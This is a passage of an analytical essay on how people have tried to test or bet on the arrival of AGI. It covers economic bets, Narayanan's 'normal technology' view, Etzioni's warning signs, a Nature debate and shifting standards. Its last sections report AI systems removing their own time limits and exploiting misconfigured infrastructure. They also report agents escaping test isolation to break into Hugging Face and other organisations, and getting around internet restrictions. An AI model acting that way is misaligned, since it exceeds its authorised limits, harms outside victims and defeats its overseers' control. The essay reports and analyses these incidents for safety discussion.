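Alexander replied that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years, according to Precariat Musings. He offered the same bet for 2036. DeBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. They had not agreed on terms when TBPN Digest summarized his interview on 18 February, and neither seems to have announced a bet since.

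DeBoer's complaint is a fair criticism of some people. The same month, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, well before the bet's deadline. The complaint is less fair to Alexander, who expects AGI in the early 2030s and so should expect a fairly normal economy in early 2029, which means a three-year bet would hardly test his view.

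The two couldn't just have changed the date, though. Over ten years, good but ordinary growth of just over 3% a year would break the upper limit on GDP. The S&P 500 had risen by roughly 260% in the decade before the offer, so the economy of 2016 to 2026 was not normal by the bet's standard either.

The disruption deBoer described has not happened. The best evidence that it has begun is the faster productivity growth of 2025, but one good year is weak evidence, and companies may blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. The best evidence against it is how far the starting values are from his limits. The condition on occupations cannot be judged until somebody defines a category.

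### Growth, unemployment and a judge in his own case

Other people did agree on economic bets, some with much better rules. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two allies staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15% in any one-year period up to the end of 2033. At those odds, his side breaks even on average if it has a 20% chance of winning.

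The terms, published as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), compare each quarter with the highest level reached up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They specify the official data series and which estimate decides a close result, and they rule out reopening the bet if the government later revises its figures. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors must count only humans. The only remaining gap is that the bettors won't choose an arbiter unless there is a dispute. The United States last grew this fast while mobilizing for the Second World War.

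Official figures might miss some of what AI produces. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet whose terms try to include it. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if world output is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half, in any year up to 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Caplan has promised to count production that statisticians leave out, such as factories that AI systems build in space for their own purposes. The bettors agreed that Caplan himself would estimate the value of those factories, so the measure is broader than official statistics but no longer independent of the bettors.

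A simpler bet shows how hard it is to isolate AI's effect. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, Grilo (2025) reports that he will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if American unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. Unemployment averaged more than 8% in every year from 2009 to 2012 and again in 2020 for reasons other than AI, so Manheim could win because of an ordinary recession. He could also lose even if AGI arrives. One reader of Grilo's post argued that AGI would cause an economic boom in which people who lost their jobs could find others, at least until robots improved.

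### A crash that could no longer happen

Some skeptics expect the AI industry to run out of money before AI has transformative effects. In 2025, Remmelt bet Marcus (not Gary Marcus) that there would be a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt would receive $25,000 if there was a crash and pay $5,000 if there wasn't, so he would break even on average if the chance of a crash was one in six. He thought it was about one in four.

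Remmelt and Marcus agreed that at least two of three things had to happen for it to count as a crash:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million
- Nvidia's data-center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026

The two AI companies soon grew far beyond these limits. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025. Early in 2026, a reader estimated that it had already earned another $3.3 billion in January and February, and that Anthropic had earned about $1.5 billion. Revenue already earned counts toward the year's total, so neither company could still fall below its limit. Nvidia could still have had a terrible quarter, but that would have met only one of the three criteria, which was not enough. The reader remarked that Marcus would win even if a solar storm knocked out all electronics for the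 rest of the year. Marcus agreed and asked for his money.

The bet's criteria for a crash have not been met. Remmelt's best evidence was that OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money on their products, but the criteria didn't include losses. He had also said that the most likely crash was one in which investors pulled out while customers mostly kept paying. That crash would not have won him the bet, because all three criteria measured sales.

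Remmelt and Marcus could have fixed the first problem by measuring from the peak, as MacAskill and Moll did. For example, they could have defined a crash as a 50% drop from a company's best quarter. To test Remmelt's actual prediction, they would also have needed a measure of investment, such as the largest technology companies' spending on data centers.

### Why adoption may take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have the most developed account of why AI's economic effects might come slowly. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning one like electricity. They don't consider themselves skeptics, and they expect AI to transform the economy as thoroughly as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades.

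Narayanan explained their view in a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul (published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026). Researchers first improve the models, companies then turn them into products, and some people start to use them. Finally, organizations rearrange themselves around the technology, which is the slowest stage. For example, early factory owners gained little when they replaced their steam engines with electric generators. They took about 40 years to learn that electric power let them lay out the whole factory differently, and to change how they hired and trained people.

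He used programming as an example. Writing and debugging code may be only a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the engineer would finish projects 1.5 times as fast, a large gain but far from tenfold.

Narayanan also thinks unreliability slows adoption. If an agent succeeds at 70% of tasks, a company can hand those tasks over when they are always the same ones, but somebody has to check everything when the failures are unpredictable. He and his colleagues found that accuracy had risen dramatically in about two years of new models, while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

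Narayanan said this view holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one still. But he warned that a company might announce recursive self-improvement when its AI had only tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the ones that worked, which makes this harder to use as a test. He also argued that even genuine recursive self-improvement would not suddenly put everyone out of work, because hospitals would still have to run clinical trials and companies would still have to reorganize.

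This is reasonable, but it means that no event in a laboratory would clearly prove him wrong. AI's effects would have to arrive much faster than those of past technologies did. He could make the test clearer by giving a number and a deadline, for instance by saying he would change his mind if AI took over half the work in several large professions within five years of being able to do it.

### A sign that comes after AGI

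Economic effects are convincing because they come at the end of the process, but this also makes them poor warnings. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives estimates of how late they might be. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His median estimates are that, once AGI exists, AI will take four years to become clearly smarter than the greatest human geniuses in most fields and ten years to actually do half of those jobs. On those figures, someone who waited for AI to take over half of knowledge work would get the warning about six years after it had surpassed those geniuses.

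Alexander admits these numbers are rough. He chose ten years partly because personal computers took about twenty to spread and AI has spread faster so far. Smaller effects would also appear before half the jobs were gone. But even if the figures are off, AI would still take time to spread after it became capable of the work. Driverless taxis, for example, do only a tiny share of American driving years after they first carried passengers.

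The delay also makes a lack of economic upheaval weak evidence that AGI is far away. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. She thinks an upheaval on deBoer's scale has a 10% chance of happening by February 2029 if AGI is near and a 2% chance if it is not. If the upheaval happens, her estimate that AGI is near rises to 56%. If it doesn't, her estimate falls only to about 19%.

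Defenders of economic tests can reply that an ability nobody can use may not be very general. A system as flexible and reliable as AGI should require firms to reorganize much less than electric motors did, because it could learn a firm's procedures, connect itself to the firm's software and train the staff. Alexander himself gives this as a reason adoption might be fast. So if a company claims to have AGI and its customers still can't trust it to handle their invoices three years later, they have probably found a weakness that the benchmarks didn't measure.

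This reply is strongest for work that anyone may legally do from a computer. It is weak for medicine, where licensing rules can exclude a capable AI, and it doesn't apply to a system that a company keeps for its own research. Alexander thinks AI might become superintelligent in a laboratory before people have given it control of much else, in which case effects on the economy may come too late to act on. Narayanan thinks AI does its good and its harm mainly through the jobs people choose to give it. If he is right, the effects come in time, because people can still refuse to give it the next job.

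Job counts may also mislead anyone looking for an earlier economic sign. Narayanan says machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed about the same, partly because cheaper translation leads people to translate more. Employment figures would therefore show almost none of this progress. A much better measure would be the share of translations delivered without a person checking them, but no government agency publishes it.

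## When a sign appears and its author is not persuaded

In 2020 Etzioni said that any one of his signs would show that AI was a lot closer to human level than he had thought. Chatbots can now hold a substantive conversation, which was one of the signs, and two others have partly appeared. He does not seem to have said that this changed his estimate.

Etzioni discussed the signs he was looking for in the World of DaaS podcast episode *Oren Etzioni* (2023), released ten weeks after ChatGPT, but he seems to have published no verdict on the original four signs since then. Looking back on 2023, he told GeekWire that the year had been "a wake-up call" and that he didn't think anyone in the field had anticipated how quickly AI would arrive in the form of ChatGPT.

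Early in 2026, Etzioni spoke to GeekWire about agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer. He disagreed with Mustafa Suleyman's description of AI as a new digital species, saying, "These are still tools." He added that "artificial reliability" was still some way off, since an agent might save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

Both remarks could be true even if every sign had appeared. A warning sign is supposed to come before AGI, so AI should still fall short of AGI when the sign appears. To show that no warning has come, Etzioni would have to check whether any of the signs have appeared.

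At a 2023 panel of the Technology Policy Institute, he had explained what he meant by a tool. A self-driving car will reduce accidents, he said, but its passengers will still tell it where to go. A tool in this sense could drive anywhere, treat patients and discuss Napoleon, so those three signs were poor choices if autonomy is what matters. Only the remaining sign, a machine formulating its own learning problems, would show that the machine was more than a tool.

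The remark about reliability fits his earlier views better. In 2020 he told Stanford HAI that GPT-3 made huge errors and that nobody would want to rely on it to formulate foreign policy. His driver and doctor signs also require coping with the unexpected, so unreliability is a good reason to say that neither has been met. But the conversation sign required a few minutes of sensible talk, so unreliability is a poor reason to reject it.

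### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, argued in a *Nature* comment that current language models already have general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests described above.)

They argued that every human has general intelligence, yet no human knows everything or can do every job, so it is unfair to demand this of a machine. They also saw no reason to require that a machine work like a brain or outperform everybody. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they used. The lowest is ordinary conversation. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few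 humans ever achieve. They thought the best models had reached the first two levels, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

Chen and his coauthors also wrote that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, where philosophers discussed their comment. Daniel Story objected that the comment's definition shifts. Chen and his coauthors begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but when critics point to tasks that involve controlling a body, the coauthors call that requirement biased toward humans. Tim Maudlin objected to judging by behavior at all, arguing that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence. A big enough table with a stored reply to every possible message could converse perfectly without being intelligent, though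 nobody could build one.

Reliability is the weakest part of their case. They answered the complaint about hallucinations by saying that people have false memories too. But one reader replied that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her answers might be wrong, while a language model's errors are hard to predict. AGI as defined here requires human-level reliability, and a system whose agents finished only about a third of OpenAI's longer research tasks in October doesn't have it. Their claim may still be right under their own definition.

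Marcus and two colleagues, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, replied in *Nature*. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accused Chen's group of confusing success on tasks with general intelligence and of weakening what AGI had always meant. They argued that companies train models on material resembling the tests, so a model that scores high may not do so when conditions change slightly.

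They added that the same behavior can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could also do this with photographs they had never seen. This did not show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. More recently, language models and people often gave news sites the same reliability ratings in a comparison. But when there was little evidence, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models' confidence stayed high.

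Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cited Eugene Goostman, a 2014 chatbot, to show that the Turing test is easy to game, although GPT-4.5 had since passed a harder version. They also cited an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This estimate is a forecast, and it depends on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on how intelligent AI is.

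### Marcus's reply and Marcus's bets

Marcus's own bets rely on lists of tasks. In 2022 he offered to count success on three of five tasks as AGI, and he later agreed with Brundage that success on eight of ten would be strong evidence of generality. It is hard to see why he would accept either result if success on tasks can't show general intelligence.

Marcus's best defense is that these tasks are unlike most benchmarks. They range from following a film to formalizing mathematics, so a model can't pass them all with a single trick. The films and novels must be new, which makes it hard to train a model on the answers. He included "reliably" in the tasks on novels and code from the start. Two years later, he added the rule that one system must do everything, but AI was still far from meeting the original terms, so he wasn't changing them to avoid losing.

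This defense answers half of the objection. A narrow test is weak evidence and a broad one is stronger, so Marcus can reject a benchmark score and still accept the result of his bet. The argument about pigeons is harder to reconcile with betting. If behavior is no evidence of the process behind it, an AI could do all ten tasks and Marcus would have no reason to change his mind. He can use that argument to predict that a system relying on shallow cues should fail when the cues change, but not to dismiss a system that still succeeds after they change.

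### Three reasons to reject a test that AI has passed

In Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), Scott Alexander described the history of AI as people promising to believe in machine intelligence once a machine does some particular thing, then not believing in it when one does. In the 1970s, some scientists thought playing chess would be the sign. When he studied philosophy around 2004, a popular view was that a computer was probably conscious if it claimed to be without being programmed to. Language models later made this claim constantly, before companies trained them not to, and people laughed it off.

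Alexander offered three explanations and accepted all of them. Intelligence may be easier to imitate than people expected. People may be too proud to credit a machine with it. Or intelligence may be made of parts that look unintelligent once somebody understands them, so any explained success seems like a trick. Each advance did look like a trick to him on its own, but when he considered them together, the doubters seemed to be raising their standard each time a machine met it.

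Only some skeptics were persuaded when the sign they had proposed appeared. A skeptic who wasn't may have changed the standard, found a fault in the test, or kept to a standard that was strict all along.

Rodney Brooks changed his standard for a driverless taxi service. His original conditions ruled out a safety driver in the car, but once taxis without one were carrying passengers, he added a category for services that depend on remote staff. An opponent could not have known from the original conditions that remote help would count against her.

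The Winograd schemas were a faulty test. In Alexander's account, which he gives from memory, alarmed scientists blamed contaminated training data. The scientists had a better case than he suggests. Others had doubted the test before any machine came close to passing it, and systems that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation. Both facts count against the test, whether or not anyone minded losing.

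The article in which Etzioni proposed his driving sign also said that limited services would not count, so he can consistently deny that the sign has appeared, even though Waymo now operates in Phoenix.

A reader can usually tell these cases apart by comparing what the proposer wrote before and after the result:

| What happened | Text written before the result | Evidence apart from the result | What the proposer should do next |
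|---|---|---|---|
| The standard changed | Lacks the new requirement | None needed | Concede the old sign, then argue for the new one |
| The test was faulty | Contains the test, and perhaps warnings about it | The system fails at closely related tasks | Admit the misjudgment and publish a replacement before the next system comes out |
| The standard was always strict | Contains the requirement that AI still fails | None needed | Leave the wording alone |

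Cases are hard to judge when the earlier text is vague. Etzioni never defined "substantive", so he could call almost any conversation too shallow without contradicting himself. He is responsible for that vagueness, and the fairest rule is to settle the doubt against the person who wrote the text.

It is legitimate to find fault with a test, but doing so should also make people trust the next test less. Suppose an onlooker starts with no idea how often such tests measure what their designers hope. She then sees machines without general intelligence succeed at three of them: chess, five-minute conversations and Winograd schemas. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next test is sound by adding one to the number of sound tests so far, which is zero, and dividing by the number of tests plus two. The result is one in five. The rule is crude, since designers learn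 from their mistakes, but a skeptic on a fourth test should be less sure of it than of the first.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to being wrong in the way set out in the table. In *On being wrong about AI*, he writes that he changed his mind sharply during the pandemic, once he saw the evidence, and accepted a two-year position at OpenAI to work on AI safety. He did not look for reasons why the results didn't count. He also says that, even with hindsight, he knows of no principle that would have let him predict them.

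### The same scrutiny for optimists

Optimists also change standards, usually in their own favor. Alexander counted pictures of robots in place of people when he claimed an early victory in his image bet. Musk moved his date for superhuman AI from 2025 to 2027 without answering Marcus's offers. The 2027 date is a new prediction, so the 2025 one still counts as a miss.

R&D World reports that in 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived. He meant an agent that could create a billion-dollar app that is popular for a while and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. One commercial hit would not make an agent AGI as defined here, because a capable adult can learn to do many jobs.

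In the same report, Greg Brockman of OpenAI says he is "70 to 80%" of the way to believing that AGI is here. Nobody can check this, because he doesn't say what makes up the other 20 or 30%. He expects AGI within a couple of years, though still "jagged", meaning brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Marcus replies that he has heard for 25 years that a little more data would solve the problem next year.

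Some people in the industry have raised the bar instead. In *Winter Garden*, Sloan imagines taking the models of 2026 back in time to the OpenAI researchers who published an influential paper shortly before many of them left to found Anthropic. He is sure they would have called these models AGI. He asks why they don't say so now, and suspects they are nervous about claiming it. Another explanation is that they have since used the models every day and seen them fail. People who watch a demonstration for an hour are poor judges of reliability, as the reaction to the Logic Theorist showed in the 1950s.

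Opinions that aren't tied to a written standard can also change quickly. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop". Two months later he called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", according to the podcast host Wiblin. Wiblin had recorded a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened, but by the time he published it, the timelines were shortening again. Karpathy may have been right both times, since the tools improved in between. But he had not said in October what an agent would have to do to impress him, so outsiders can't tell how much of his change of opinion was due to better tools.

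Skeptics like Etzioni, Caplan and Vitor deserve credit for writing down claims that others could check. Their mistakes are easier to list as a result, so they look worse than people who said only that AI was overhyped or that AGI was coming soon. One commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* thought Etzioni's 2020 article was progress in itself, because it asked how people would recognize AGI's approach, whereas some machine-learning researchers had previously declared AGI impossible.

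### Signs of danger

Alexander's essay also discussed signs that AI had become dangerous. He wrote that people in 2010 would have counted it as a sign if an AI lied to its users, edited its own code or broke out of its testing environment. By 2024 all of these had happened in some form, but they seemed dull.

The Japanese company Sakana built a system to write computer-science papers under a time limit. When the system ran out of time, it removed the limit. A programmer who investigated found that the system's coding tool works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix, so deleting the limit was an obvious response. In another case, OpenAI told its model o1 to break into a protected file, but the testers had set up the exercise wrongly and the file wasn't reachable. The model found a badly configured part of the system that should have been off limits, and used it to start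 a new environment that contained the file. OpenAI called the behavior benign, but noted that the model had gathered extra resources to reach its goal in a way nobody expected.

Alexander imagined a future in which everybody knows that AIs sometimes try to escape from their computers and leaves the problem to cybersecurity staff. He thought nothing would seem scary once a real AI had done it, which would make it very hard to agree on a red line.

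He was only partly right. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated for a test of their hacking ability, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This time OpenAI did not treat the behavior as a curiosity. People may find it easier to agree on a red line when there is a victim, and the earlier cases had harmed nobody outside the test.

### Whether anyone used the time to prepare

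Etzioni promised that a sign would leave "ample time" to design off-switches and choose red lines. Developers did adopt limits in 2026, but mostly because something had gone wrong.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). After finding that its own models had breached three organizations during tests, Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September OpenAI stopped most work with its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model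 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

In one case, a company did restrict a model because of a threshold it had set beforehand. OpenAI's safety rules define a "Critical" level of ability at cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, so it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) confirmed that the model had reached the level, and OpenAI restricted the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The threshold worked much as Etzioni wanted a sign to work, but it marked an ability to do harm rather than a step toward general intelligence.

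Governments did less. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, as the Associated Press explained in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI, some until the end of 2027 and others until later. Driving is one of Etzioni's signs, but California banned Waymo's freeway rides in response to incidents.

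Nobody can tell yet whether the signs leave ample time, because the interval can't be measured until AGI arrives. The best evidence for Etzioni is that chatbots have probably been able to hold a substantive conversation since 2023, and AGI has not followed. The best evidence against him is that in July OpenAI could have used its off-switch at any time but didn't know it needed to. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from the 11th to the 13th, and OpenAI did not conclude until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

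Nobody seems to have treated the conversation sign as the time to start preparing, either. Etzioni had not said who would announce that a sign had appeared or what anyone would then have to do. OpenAI specified both for its threshold, but it announces the result itself and loses money if the threshold has been met.
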